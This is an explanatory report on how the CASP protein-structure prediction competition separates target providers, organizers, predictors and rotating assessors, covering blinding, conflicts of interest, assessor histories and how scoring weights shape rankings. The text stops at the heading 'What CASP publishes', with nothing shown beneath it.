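# Separating organizers, predictors and independent assessors in blind scientific competitions

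## What is a blind scientific competition, and who does what in CASP?

In a blind scientific competition, researchers submit their answers to a problem before the correct answer is public. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is one such competition, for computer methods that predict the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. A committee of scientists has run it every two years since 1994. The committee leaves the judging to outside scientists, who change from round to round and may not compete in the part of the test that they judge.

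A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Their order is the protein's sequence, and the three-dimensional shape into which the chain folds is its structure. What a protein does depends heavily on its structure. Myoglobin, an example in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, stores oxygen in muscle because a pocket in its structure holds an iron-containing molecule that can bind oxygen. Finding a structure by experiment is hard. Researchers have to purify the protein, often grow crystals of it, and then locate its atoms with a technique such as X-ray crystallography, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. Predicting a structure means computing the positions of the atoms from the sequence, without doing the experiment.

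Checking a prediction against a structure that is already public proves little. Experimenters deposit their structures in an open archive, the Protein Data Bank, which developers use to build prediction methods, so a program's training data may include the test protein. Developers may also adjust a program until it reproduces the known structure, without intending to cheat, or report only the proteins on which it did well. Setting the prediction deadline before the structure is published prevents anyone from fitting a method to the answer. In CASP the organizers also choose the proteins, so groups cannot select test sets that favor their own methods. Predictors may still legitimately use the known structures of related proteins.

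CASP drew wide notice in 2020, at its fourteenth round, when Google DeepMind's deep-learning program AlphaFold2 often came as close to the experimental structures of single proteins as a second experiment might have. The organizers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), write in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that it largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) ranks AlphaFold as the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date. DeepMind did not pick the test proteins or assess its own predictions, so outsiders had less reason to discount the result. Anyone judging an AI company's claims about its own general-purpose models would like similar evidence, which is why CASP is worth considering as a possible pattern for evaluating those models.

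### The roles

Each round depends on target providers, the laboratories that determine structures by experiment and offer them to CASP before publication. Each molecule that the organizers accept becomes a target. In CASP16, the 2024 round, 56 groups from 15 countries provided the 101 targets that assessors judged, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The drug companies Hoffmann-La Roche and Idorsia contributed sets of proteins with drug-like molecules bound to them. Providers agree to keep their structures out of papers, preprints and conference material until the prediction period ends. In return, CASP invites them to co-author articles in the special journal issue on the round.

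The organizers of CASP17, the 2026 round, are a committee of five chaired by John Moult of the University of Maryland (CASP, 2026). They set the categories, accept or decline the structures offered as targets, run the conference, and decide which targets go to every group and which go only to automatic servers. The CASP17 call for targets gave the rule of thumb that a molecule is probably too easy to use as a target if AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2, already models it well. CASP17 scores therefore describe performance on cases that the organizers expected to be difficult, rather than accuracy on a typical protein.

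The Prediction Center, a data office at the University of California, Davis, sends out the targets, collects the predictions and computes standard scores. Two of the five organizers also work at that university.

Predictors are the competitors. Some are expert groups, who may combine human judgement with any software they like. Others are servers, programs that must return a structure with no human intervention. Participation is open to all, but CASP's *Registration Instructions* generally limit a person to one expert group and one server group. A laboratory that wants more entries must explain why, for instance because it is testing two conceptually different methods. The assessors and organizers later review these entries and may disqualify any that are not really different. Without this rule, a laboratory could enter many near-copies and advertise only the best-scoring one.

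Each team of assessors judges one category, comparing the predictions with the experimental structures and writing the official analysis. The Prediction Center gives the teams its scores, and they may add their own measures. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, their report as organizers of the seventh round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) call it a key principle that outsiders have primary responsibility for interpreting the results. They say this brings in new ideas about how to measure success and keeps the organizers' own biases from determining the outcome. CASP17 has five assessment teams. For example, Marta Szachniuk and Maciej Antczak of Poznan University of Technology judge the RNA category with Eric Westhof of the University of Strasbourg.

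Three other parties are less directly involved in a round. The seven-member scientific advisory board includes David Baker of the University of Washington and John Jumper of Google DeepMind. The US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health, sponsors the Prediction Center. The journal *Proteins* publishes the official papers.

| Role | What it does | What it knows | When it learns it |
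|---|---|---|---|
| Target providers | Determine structures by experiment; offer them as targets and keep them confidential | The answer | Before everyone else, though some solve the structure only after offering it |
| Organizers | Choose targets and categories; recruit assessors; hold the conference | The targets on offer; the answers | Targets when providers submit them; answers by 1 September 2026 at the latest |
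| Prediction Center | Releases targets, collects predictions, computes scores | Which group sent which prediction; the answers | Group names on submission; answers when providers deliver them |
| Predictors | Compute and submit structures | The sequence; later the answer and their scores | Sequence on release; answer and scores in late November |
| Assessors | Judge one category; write the official analysis | The answers, the predictions and the scores; later the group names | Predictions and scores from August to October; names after they have presented their rankings (the practice in CASP7) |
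| Advisory board | Advises the organizers | CASP17's public description mentions no access to targets or predictions | Not specified |
| Funder | Pays for the Prediction Center's work | CASP17's public description mentions no access to targets or predictions | Not specified |
| Journal | Publishes the assessors' and predictors' papers | The manuscripts | After the conference |

### CASP17 from registration to publication

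Registration opened on 31 March 2026. On 13 April the Prediction Center began checking that it could reach the servers, and the first targets went out in the week of 27 April. Providers could offer a structure until 10 July, through a web form, by email or by ticking a box when depositing it in the Protein Data Bank, which then withholds the structure, currently for eight weeks. In its *Target Submission Instructions*, CASP promises a decision within three days.

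Most targets in CASP17 are molecules or groups of molecules whose sequence the Prediction Center posts on a public list and sends directly to the servers. Expert groups usually have two weeks to respond, and servers have 72 hours. A group can submit up to five models per target. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, the Prediction Center released protein targets in two stages. In the first, predictors received the sequence but not the stoichiometry, which is the number of copies of each chain in the complete structure. The Prediction Center then released the targets with more than one chain a second time and included the stoichiometry. Three days into this second stage, the MassiveFold team published, for anyone to use, a large set of models made with versions of AlphaFold.

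The timetable for one target, a complex numbered H2324, shows how the stages fit together. It appears in *Round 65*, the announcement and schedule published by CAPRI, a sister contest on how molecules bind to each other that runs jointly with CASP. The second stage for H2324 opened on 7 May, and servers had until 10 May and expert groups until 21 May. From 22 to 26 May, CAPRI ran an additional contest on the same target. It pooled the models that groups had sent through CAPRI's system, shuffled them, removed the names and asked participants to pick the best. CAPRI has its own evaluation team, so two sets of judges examine the leading models for a shared target, and they meet to discuss how to publish their findings.

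In early June, about six weeks into the season, CASP had 269 registered groups, of which 195 were expert groups and 74 were servers. A laboratory that enters both an expert group and a server registers twice, so there can be more groups than laboratories. In CASP16, 110 research groups entered 200 methods. By early June the Prediction Center had received 25,945 submissions, and the final number is higher because targets kept coming for almost two more months. It had also released 19 protein complexes with their stoichiometry by then. The joint round with CAPRI alone had covered 54 targets when it closed in August. According to CASP, the first round, in 1994, had 35 groups and 33 targets, with three outside teams as judges.

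The organizers had planned to end the season on 31 August but declared it over as of 11 September. Providers had to deliver their experimental data by 1 September. Evaluation was to run from August to October, while predictors wrote abstracts describing their methods. A group that does not send an abstract gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference. A company can therefore enter CASP with a proprietary program, but it must give some account of how the program works to receive credit.

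In November the organizers invite the groups with the most accurate models and the most interesting methods to speak. CASP scheduled the release of the assessment results for the day before the conference, which opened in Rome on 30 November and where the assessors and the rest of the field met to discuss them. On the opening day 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had taken first place in several tasks, including predicting single proteins and immune complexes. Their information came from the supercomputing center, so the report is a competitor's account of its own scores.

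The assessors publish their analysis later, in a special issue of *Proteins*. Moult and colleagues report that the assessors' and predictors' papers for CASP7 were all peer reviewed. The issue on CASP16, a round held in 2024, is dated January 2026, so the official analysis of CASP17 may not appear until a year or more after the scores.

### Two kinds of blinding

CASP withholds the answer from the predictors and the predictors' names from the assessors. These measures guard against different problems, and different people are responsible for keeping each secret.

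Keeping the answers from the predictors depends mainly on the target providers, who need to keep each structure confidential only until the prediction deadline for that target. If information comes out early and someone notices, the organizers can cancel the target without affecting the rest of the results. The losses in CASP7, in 2006, were typical. The Prediction Center released 104 sequences, and experimental details arrived for 102 of them. The organizers cancelled four targets because information had come out early, and the assessors cancelled three more because the experimental structures were poor, leaving 95.

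Under identity blinding, the assessors do not know which group made which prediction. This depends on the Prediction Center, which records the sender of every model. In CASP7 the assessors learned the names only after they had presented their results to one another and to the organizers at a planning meeting. Moult and colleagues describe this as the standing practice and say its purpose is to avoid bias in the ranking. The risk of bias is greater when the ranking depends on judgment, as it did in CASP7 at least for the hardest targets, those with no related structure to start from. The assessors of those targets found the standard score useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they had to inspect the models by eye to reach a final order. A judge who knew that a model came from a famous laboratory, or from a rival, could be biased without being aware of it.

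CASP hides predictors' identities from assessors, but it publishes the assessors' names before the season ends, so predictors can know who will judge them. The rules forbid participants to contact assessors directly with queries. Hiding identities also doesn't prevent bias in the choice of measure. Someone who has spent years on one approach to prediction can rank anonymous models impartially by a measure that happens to suit that approach. CASP protects against this through role separation, the rule that different people run the test, take it and judge it.

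## Who becomes a CASP assessor, and how does rotation work?

CASP finds its assessors in the same research community as its competitors. A grant abstract for the Prediction Center, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describes them as experts in modeling or a related experimental field. Such experts have often competed in CASP or may want to, so independent judging depends on how CASP chooses assessors, how far it bars them from competing and how often it replaces them.

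### How CASP chooses assessors

Predictors once had some formal influence over the choice of assessors, although it was spread over about thirty people. At its third round, in 1998, CASP introduced three consultancy groups of about ten veteran predictors each, and these groups were still helping to choose assessors at CASP5, in 2002. Predictors also voted on CASP's policies and on the next organizing team.

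By CASP7, in 2006, the organizers no longer mentioned the consultancy groups when describing how CASP works. Moult and colleagues still describe a meeting at each conference where predictors vote on policy, particularly major changes, but they do not mention a vote on assessors. They say the organizers are responsible for all aspects of the experiment.

CASP publishes the name, category and institution of each CASP17 assessor. It does not explain who proposed them, what qualifications the organizers looked for, or whether candidates had to declare conflicts of interest. The five organizers most likely invite assessors directly.

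If the organizers choose the assessors, then mostly the same people choose them each time, even though the assessors change. The same five organizers have run every round from CASP14 to CASP17. Two of them, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis, were already on the team that ran the first round, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP1*. Organizers with a firm view of how to measure progress could recruit assessors who share it. There is no sign of this at CASP7, where the assessors added their own measures and changed some existing ones, but CASP has no published safeguard against it.

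From CASP14 to CASP17, the organizers named 21 people to fill 27 assessor places. They came from nine countries, and all worked at universities or research institutes except Patrick Walters of the drug company Relay Therapeutics, who judged predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins in CASP15.

### The bar on competing

Under current CASP policy, assessors cannot take part as predictors in "the relevant parts of the experiment". The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP14* (2020) already used this wording. The organizers do not define "relevant parts", but the phrase probably means the category that the assessor judges. If so, someone who judges RNA predictions could still submit protein structures in the same round.

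CASP17 has one assessor for immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, and another for difficult proteins and other complexes. A laboratory could use much the same software for both categories, so an assessor of immune complexes who entered the other category would have a personal interest in the choice of measures. Identity blinding would not remove that interest.

The policy is also unclear about whom it covers. Gaetano Montelione of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute leads a team from several institutions that judges conformational ensembles, the different shapes that one molecule can take, but CASP names only him. Official lists have left out team members before. *CASP14 Introduction* (Moult, 2020) named additional members, including Lisa Kinch alongside Nick Grishin of the University of Texas Southwestern. The bar presumably applies to everyone who helps with the scoring,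 but CASP does not say so, nor does it address an assessor's students or close collaborators who want to compete.

The bar also lasts only one round. An assessor may return as a competitor two years later, and a competitor may become an assessor without a waiting period. A returning assessor has spent months studying other groups' models, but the advantage is probably small because CASP makes the models and scores public. A longer ban would make recruitment harder, since an active research group that agrees to judge already gives up its entry in that category and must wait two years to compete in it again.

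### Who has served

The categories in the table have changed several times. In the early rounds, comparative modeling meant building a model from the known structure of a closely related protein. Fold recognition meant finding a more distant relative to use as a guide. Ab initio prediction, later called new fold or free modeling, covered proteins with no usable relative. At CASP14 the organizers called the hardest group "topology", and at CASP15 they stopped dividing single proteins in this way.

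The names for CASP9 to CASP13 come from a post by kfidelis (2018), in *Discussion*, on CASP's forum about how assessors had judged free modeling. The poster is evidently the organizer Krzysztof Fidelis. "Among others" marks rounds that had additional assessors. The table omits CASP3, CASP6 and CASP8, so it may undercount returning assessors.

| Round | Assessors | Also named in an earlier row |
|---|---|---|
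| CASP1 (1994) | Michael James (comparative modeling); Shoshana Wodak (fold recognition); Fred Cohen (ab initio) | First round |
| CASP2 (1996) | Arthur Lesk (ab initio), among others | None |
| CASP4 (2000) | Anna Tramontano (comparative modeling); Manfred Sippl (fold recognition); Arthur Lesk (new folds) | Lesk |
| CASP5 (2002) | Tramontano; Nick Grishin; among others | Tramontano |
| CASP7 (2006) | Torsten Schwede (template-based models); Neil Clarke (template-free models); Randy Read (high accuracy); Alfonso Valencia (function); Michael Tress (domains); Lorenza Bordoli (disorder) | None |
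| CASP9 (2010) | Grishin, among others | Grishin |
| CASP10 (2012) | B.K. Lee; Gaetano Montelione; David Jones; among others | None |
| CASP11 (2014) | Grishin; Roland Dunbrack; among others | Grishin |
| CASP12 (2016) | Matteo Dal Peraro and Luciano Abriata; Francesco Gervasio; among others | None |
| CASP13 (2018) | Dal Peraro and Abriata, among others | Dal Peraro, Abriata |
| CASP14 (2020) | Andrei Lupas (high accuracy); Grishin (topology); Valencia (contacts); Daniel Rigden (refinement); Ezgi Karaca (complexes); Chaok Seok (accuracy estimates); Sandor Vajda and Dima Kozakov (function) | Grishin, Valencia |
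| CASP15 (2022) | Rigden (single proteins); Karaca (complexes); Gabriel Studer (accuracy estimates); Patrick Walters (ligands); Rhiju Das (RNA) | Rigden, Karaca |
| CASP16 (2024) | Grishin and Qian Cong (proteins and complexes); Read (accuracy estimates); Michael Gilson (ligands); Das and Eric Westhof (RNA); Montelione (ensembles) | Grishin, Read, Das, Montelione |
| CASP17 (2026) | Dawid Zyla (immune complexes); Ronan Keegan (difficult proteins and complexes); Janani Durairaj (ligands); Marta Szachniuk, Maciej Antczak and Westhof (RNA); Montelione (ensembles) | Westhof, Montelione |

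In the last four rounds, people who had already served filled at least 10 of the 27 places. The other 17 went to people with no earlier row in the table, but several of them had worked on assessments before. According to the list of CASP15 papers in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Message Board* (2024), Keegan co-authored the assessment of single proteins, Durairaj that of ligands and Westhof that of RNA. Counting these three as returning raises the total to 13.

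Szachniuk also had an earlier connection to CASP assessment, as the organizers planned to assess RNA in 2022 in collaboration with her group, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP15* (2022). Only two CASP17 assessors, Zyla and Szachniuk's colleague Antczak, have no known earlier part in assessment. Zyla is assessing the category that the organizers created for this round.

Rotation in CASP is therefore partial, and some categories change assessors gradually. Das was the only named assessor for RNA in 2022. He shared the job with Westhof in 2024, and Westhof continued in 2026 with two new colleagues. None of the 21 people was a named assessor in three consecutive rounds, although Westhof also worked on the paper for CASP15, the 2022 round.

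Grishin has been the most frequent assessor in the central part of the contest, although rotation has kept him from holding the post continuously. He has assessed in at least five rounds, and his team judged the hardest single proteins in three of the six rounds from CASP9 to CASP14. In CASP16 he and Cong judged both single proteins and complexes, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP16* (2024).

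### Careers that cross between roles

Because CASP has run for more than thirty years, many people have held more than one role in it. Shoshana Wodak judged fold recognition in 1994. By 2000 she was competing, and *Analysis and Assessment of Comparative Modeling Predictions in CASP4* (Tramontano, Leplae and Morea, 2001) includes scores for a group entered as Shoshana-Wodak. Moult's 2020 slides listed her and Marc Lensink as assessors for CAPRI.

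Some assessors had previously competed as predictors. According to Murzin (2001), Manfred Sippl led one of the most successful prediction teams in the first three rounds before judging fold recognition at CASP4 with his group's help. The CASP4 rankings also include a group entered as Dunbrack, and Roland Dunbrack became an assessor at CASP11.

Assessors who have competed successfully know how methods work and where they tend to fail. They may also be ranking the work of someone who will judge them in a later round. An assessor could be lenient toward a likely future judge, or harsh toward a past one. Identity blinding limits this risk while assessors rank the models, but it gives less protection afterwards, when they know the names and write their papers.

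Some assessors later become organizers. Tramontano judged predictions at CASP4 and CASP5 and was an organizer by CASP7. Torsten Schwede judged template-based modeling at CASP7 and has been on the organizing committee since at least CASP14. The committee gains members who understand the assessors' workload, but an assessor who hopes to join it has some reason to avoid offending the organizers.

Former assessors also advise CASP. David Jones assessed at CASP10, and he and Grishin have both been on the scientific advisory board since at least CASP14. Grishin was on the board while he was assessing in 2020 and 2024.

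One person can become closely associated with a category, as Montelione has with ensembles. He was an assessor at CASP10 and helped write the paper on the pilot test of ensembles in CASP15. In February 2024 he gave a talk on organizing the CASP16 ensemble experiment, and he later judged its results. He is judging ensembles again in CASP17. Few people may have the expertise to do this, but the role of lead assessor for ensembles has not yet passed to someone new.

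### What rotation gains

New assessors bring different ideas about what makes a prediction good. At CASP7, each of the three people judging three-dimensional models added a test or score of his own. Experienced assessors can do the same. Grishin had already served at CASP5 when his team created QCS at CASP9, a score meant to reproduce the judgment of an expert comparing two structures by eye.

Rotation should also stop one team from controlling the criteria for long. A forum post by kfidelis records the criteria that successive assessment teams used for free modeling. At CASP11, Grishin's team ranked groups by a combination of six scores, two of which, including QCS, came from its own work as assessors at CASP9. Dal Peraro and Abriata took over at CASP12 and replaced the combination with a single score, GDT_TS, for the official ranking. GDT_TS is based on how much of a protein a model places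 close to its true position, and CASP has used it since at least 2000.

Dal Peraro and Abriata were free to drop Grishin's formula and did so, but their team still used some earlier measures. It chose which models to inspect by eye using six scores, including QCS and some that B.K. Lee's team had proposed at CASP10. A measure can therefore outlast the assessor who introduced it, but only if later assessors find it useful.

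People in permanent positions, including Schwede and Fidelis, who now sit on the organizing committee, still have a good deal of influence over the tools assessors use. Schwede's group developed LDDT, a score that compares distances between atoms, and Montelione, Grishin and Dunbrack all used it as assessors. Fidelis's group and a collaborator developed SphereGrinder, a score based on small regions of the structure, which Jones, Dunbrack and Gervasio used. The assessors chose these measures themselves and had sound technical reasons for doing so.

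### What rotation costs

A new assessor has to learn a demanding job quickly. At CASP4, Tramontano and colleagues had a few weeks to evaluate hundreds of models from tens of groups, and called the task "overwhelming". They considered visual inspection the best way to judge a model but had too many to inspect, so they relied mainly on scores from the Prediction Center and checked a selection by eye. Murzin reports that all three principal assessors in that round asked colleagues for help.

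Assessors now have about three months, but submissions have grown from just over 100 predictions at CASP1 to more than 120,000 models at CASP16. A team that has served before can reuse its procedures. For example, Dal Peraro and Abriata built a web application for browsing models at CASP12 and planned to use a similar procedure at CASP13, concentrating on the three scores they had found most informative.

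Changing assessors also makes it harder to compare rounds. Free modeling groups were ranked on six combined scores at CASP11, but their official ranking at CASP12 depended on only one. At CASP7, Clarke changed the criteria for judging predictions of which parts of a protein chain lie close together, known as contact predictions. Moult and colleagues acknowledge that this change affected how useful contact prediction methods appeared to be.

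CASP reduces these difficulties in several ways, including putting new assessors in touch with previous ones. In May 2006, when the CASP7 prediction season opened, the new teams and the previous assessors attended a planning meeting in New York. CASP does not mention such a meeting in its public description of CASP17, though the organizers may still hold one. The 2018 forum post served a similar purpose. It explained the available scores, and Dal Peraro and Abriata edited the part on what they had done at CASP12.

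The Prediction Center also takes over evaluation methods that assessors have developed. CASP15 included pilot tests for RNA, ligands and ensembles, and its assessors had to try out software and measures themselves before recommending procedures for the next round. According to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, the Center built these procedures into its system and ran all the CASP16 evaluations in those categories, so that the new assessors could concentrate on analyzing the results. This saves time, but new assessors start from the previous team's choices and would lose some of that time if they replaced them.

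To keep rounds comparable, CASP asks assessors to base their criteria on those of earlier rounds. Assessors may add new measures, but where possible CASP also evaluates the results by the previous round's criteria, so readers can see what difference a change makes. The CASP12 free-modeling assessors did something similar, repeating their GDT_TS ranking with other measures, including some from previous rounds. They found the same groups at the top, so the change of formula probably made little difference to who won.

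The rule helps less when a category is new, because there are no earlier criteria to apply. Assessors also usually rank groups by Z-scores, which measure how far a model is above or below the average for the same target. Even with the rule, a group could have a lower Z-score than two years earlier simply because its rivals had improved.

Raw scores such as GDT_TS avoid that problem, and in 2019 the Prediction Center recalculated results from early rounds with updated comparison programs. The targets still differ between rounds. CASP17's are deliberately hard, so its average scores could be lower than CASP16's even if the methods had improved.

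## What do CASP assessors know, what do they decide, and what do they publish?

Rotation limits how long anyone judges a category, but within a round an assessor can still change who wins by choosing measures, setting weights or dropping targets. CASP guards against favoritism mainly by hiding predictors' identities from assessors.

### What assessors know while they rank

At CASP7 the Prediction Center gave each accepted submission an accession number as a record that the group had made a prediction for that target. Assessors now log in to the Center's system with a password and see results without the groups' names, according to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*.

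The predictors' names stay hidden until each assessment team has presented its ranking at the planning meeting. An assessor who has already shown a ranking to colleagues cannot easily revise it after learning how a friend ranked. In CASP12 (2016), the prediction season ended in August, the assessors reported at a meeting in October and then learned the names, and the conference took place in December.

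Assessors need the groups' names for much of their remaining work. To explain why some groups did better, they have to connect the results to the methods described in the groups' abstracts. They also need the names to check multiple entries from one laboratory. Assessors are therefore not blinded to the groups' identities when they write their analysis.

The ban on contacting assessors supports the blinding during the season. CASP tells participants to send their questions to its own email address instead. A predictor who asked an assessor about a problem with a model would reveal whose model it was, and a predictor who argued for a certain measure might influence the ranking. The rule covers only queries, not the ordinary contact that assessors and predictors have as colleagues in a small field.

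### Entrants who want to stay anonymous

Some groups also want to hide their names from the public. CASP first allowed anonymous registration at its thirteenth round, in 2018, to encourage newcomers and the exploration of new methods. Under that round's policy, groups had to apply, and the organizers reviewed each application. An anonymous group submitted the usual abstract, which CASP would not normally release, and a second description of its method, without identifying details, for release.

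The anonymity policy had two main exceptions. CASP would name the top performers in each category even if they had registered anonymously. If a group published its own account of its CASP results, the organizers treated that as permission to reveal the group's scores so that readers could check its claims. Otherwise the organizers promised to do their best to protect anonymity but did not guarantee it.

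Anonymity mostly protected groups that did badly. A company could enter anonymously, say nothing about a weak result, and agree to be named if it did well. But it could not advertise a good score while keeping its other results private. CASP17's public description and registration instructions do not mention anonymous entry, so the option may no longer exist.

### When assessors can guess the names

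An assessor who isn't told which group made a model may still recognize the group's work. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the official analysis of single proteins in the 2024 round, describes some models that looked quite different from most others. Standard programs tended to bend one target, a long tail-fiber protein from a virus that infects bacteria. The MULTICOM team knew that such proteins are usually straight, so it modeled the protein in three overlapping segments and joined them. For another viral protein, only a few groups found the correct shape. The Wallner group, which had done well in CASP15 by generating very large numbers of models, found it in four of its five models. A specialist might have guessed the source in either case, although Yuan and colleagues do not report that anyone did.

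Some models are also public while the assessors are working. In CASP16 the organizers asked the team behind ColabFold, a free tool for running AlphaFold2, to post its models online after the server deadline for each target. ColabFold was also an entrant, so an assessor could have identified its entry by comparing coordinates. This does little harm because ColabFold serves as a reference point rather than a contender. A competitor that posted its models during the season would be just as easy to identify.

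Abstracts could cause a similar problem. In CASP17 the organizers planned to collect them in early September, in the middle of the evaluation, and publish them in late October. CASP does not say when assessors may first read them.

Guessing who submitted a prediction is easier when a category has few entrants. CASP's count from early June 2026 lists 108 groups and 27 servers with models of protein complexes, but only 34 groups and 24 servers estimating how accurate models are. In CASP16, 32 research groups submitted models for the drug companies' ligand sets, and 28 groups entered the first stage of a test of how well they could predict the strength of ligand binding. An experienced assessor probably knows most of the laboratories in a field that small and the software they use.

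CASP does not appear to ask assessors to guess which group made which predictions, so nobody knows how often the blinding fails. A failure does not affect the ranking if the assessors apply a formula fixed in advance, but it can if they rank by eye or choose the formula after seeing the scores.

### Standard scores and the assessors' own judgment

The Prediction Center computes the standard scores, but assessors help choose them. Before CASP16, organizers and assessors reviewed the measures together and cut the number of evaluation tools from more than 30 to 20. They dropped measures that were too coarse for today's more accurate models or that assessors had rarely used in the previous three rounds.

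Assessors can also check the Center's calculations. Yuan and colleagues recalculated one of the main scores for the CASP16 models with their own version of the comparison program and got identical values.

In a new category, the assessors may have to do the calculations as well as interpret them. They did both in the CASP15 pilot tests, and the Center took over the scoring for CASP16. This was particularly useful for RNA, where the amount of data grew about fivefold as the number of targets rose from 12 to 35 and the number of methods from 42 to 65. The Center kept the measures that the CASP15 assessors had tried and added two variants that the CASP16 assessors requested. For ligands, it used a CASP15 score, corrected so that models properly lose points for contacts that do not exist.

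Assessors did more of the work for ensembles. The Center compared the submitted models with each known conformation of a target, but the assessors devised the method for combining these comparisons into one score per group.

Assessors also did the scoring in several tests that were new in CASP16. They judged predictions of binding strength and of how two parts of a protein joined by a flexible link move. The RNA assessors used tools they had developed themselves for a test on the water and ions surrounding an RNA molecule. When one team writes the software, runs it and interprets the output, nobody else in the round may be in a position to notice a mistake or a convenient choice. Moving the calculations to the Center in the next round separates these tasks.

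CAPRI's assessors have less choice than CASP's. Its criteria have been in use for many years, and they rate each model of a complex as high, medium or acceptable quality, or as incorrect. Incorrect models do not count in the rankings. Fixed criteria make rounds easier to compare and give assessors fewer opportunities to favor anyone. They can also become outdated as methods improve, and predictors can tune their software to them. For targets that the two contests share, readers can see whether a group's standing depends on the choices of CASP's assessors.

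### Choices that assessors made at CASP7

The organizers of CASP7 were pleased with what their assessors had added to the standard scores. Randy Read, who judged the high-accuracy category, tested whether predictions could help experimenters solve crystal structures. X-ray crystallography records how a crystal scatters X-rays, but the measurements lack part of the information needed to locate the atoms. Researchers can often recover it by fitting an approximate model of the molecule into the crystal, a technique called molecular replacement. Read used the predictions as the approximate models. His test was useful because experimenters use models this way. In CASP16, a measure of usefulness for molecular replacement made up one-sixth of the total weight in the scoring of single proteins.

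Torsten Schwede, who assessed models built from related structures, introduced a score for how well a model preserves the true structure's hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help hold a folded chain in place. He also compared each model with what a predictor could have obtained from the single best known related structure. By this comparison, many models were better than people had thought. His choices affected both the ranking of the groups and how well the field seemed to be doing.

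Neil Clarke, who judged the hardest targets, systematically compared the rankings by GDT_TS and by eye to find where they disagreed. In effect, he also tested his own procedure by working out how many of the models with the highest GDT_TS an assessor has to look at, since a shortlist that is too short may leave out the best model by eye.

The CASP7 assessors also helped decide which targets belonged in the category for proteins without a usable related structure. The category included some targets because methods that ignore related structures had clearly produced the best results on them, so nobody could settle that part of the boundary before seeing the predictions.

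The assessors reasonably cancelled three targets with poor experimental structures, since a group should not lose points for failing to match a wrong structure. Cancelling a target still affects the ranking, because any group that did well on it loses the credit.

Such decisions have become more delicate as predictions have improved. In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures that had poor geometry. For one doubtful structure, a protein from a turkey virus, they suggested that the predicted shape might be a real alternative. They also think disagreement with predictions could help researchers find errors in experimental structures. But if assessors dropped targets because of that disagreement, they would remove the cases where predictors did worst, and accuracy would look better than it was. It would be safer to judge an experimental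 structure by its own quality before looking at the models.

### How weights can decide the winner

Much can depend on the choice of weights. In a hypothetical example, two groups, A and B, have scores between 0 and 1 on two measures.

| Group | Measure one | Measure two | Total using measure one alone | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

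Group A wins on measure one alone, and group B wins if both measures count equally. If measure one gets a share *w* of the weight, A's total is 0.2 + 0.8*w* and B's is 0.8 − 0.1*w*, so they tie when *w* is two-thirds. With 70% of the weight on measure one, A wins by 0.76 to 0.73. With 60%, B wins by 0.74 to 0.68.

An assessor could defend a weight of either 60% or 70% on scientific grounds, and readers could not tell from the formula whether the assessor chose it to help one group. Whoever sets the weights should therefore not know which group is A and which is B. They should also not belong to either group, since a member of group A might recognize the group's models or favor the measure that suits its method.

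The weights affect which group wins because each group leads on a different measure. If A led on both, B could not win under any weights.

### The CASP16 ranking of single proteins

To assess 125 expert groups and 36 servers, Yuan and colleagues examined which of the classic measures tended to rise and fall together, and chose nine to represent the different types.

| Measure | What it rewards | Weight |
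|---|---|---|
| GDT_HA | Placing as much of the protein as possible very close to its true position | 1/6 |
| QSE | Estimating correctly how accurate each part of the model is | 1/6 |
| reLLG_const | Being useful for molecular replacement | 1/6 |
| SphGr (SphereGrinder) | Matching the structure within small regions | 1/8 |
| CAD_AA | Reproducing the areas of contact between amino acids | 1/8 |
| GDC_SC | Placing the side chains of amino acids correctly | 1/16 |
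| AL0_P | Aligning amino acids with their correct positions | 1/16 |
| lDDT | Reproducing distances between nearby atoms | 1/16 |
| MolProbity | Obeying the physical and chemical rules that structures normally follow | 1/16 |

The three weights of one-sixth match those of CASP15. The team chose the other weights based on precedent and its own view of what was important. It then tested how much the weights mattered by removing each measure in turn. The ranking stayed very similar and the top groups largely the same, because most of the measures give similar results.

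MolProbity was the exception. It does not compare the model with the experimental structure, groups varied widely on it, and the winners often scored relatively poorly. Giving it much more weight would have changed the ranking significantly. Yuan and colleagues kept its weight low, as in CASP15, so that it would not dominate, and encouraged future participants to pay more attention to physical validity. This weighting decision affected the result most, and they say so and give their reasons.

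They also had to decide how heavily to penalize poor models. CASP assessors often count any Z-score below 0 as 0, so a bad model counts the same as an average one. Yuan and colleagues tried this but preferred a floor of −2, and they gave missing predictions the same score. In another hypothetical case, group C has Z-scores of 2 and −2 on two targets, and group D has 0.5 on both. C wins 2 to 1 with a floor of 0, but D wins 1 to 0 with a floor of −2. A floor of 0 encourages risky new methods, while the lower floor rewards consistency. The team chose the lower floor because most groups now predict most targets well, and because it separated the groups better.

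The assessors also decided which of a group's five models to count. CASP asks groups to put the model they trust most first. The main ranking used each group's best model, wherever the group had placed it. When the assessors ranked groups by their first model instead, the entry from AlphaFold3's public server rose to second place and was not statistically worse than the winner. Ranking by first models is arguably closer to everyday use, because a user without an experimental structure cannot know which of five models is best. Many of the leading groups put their best model first only slightly more often than the 20% expected by chance.

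Jianyi Yang's laboratory won by either method, and its three entries took the top three places in the main ranking. The assessors' choices therefore had little effect on who won the single-protein category in CASP16, although they did affect the places below. The measures may agree less in other categories, where prediction methods are less mature.

### What CASP publishes

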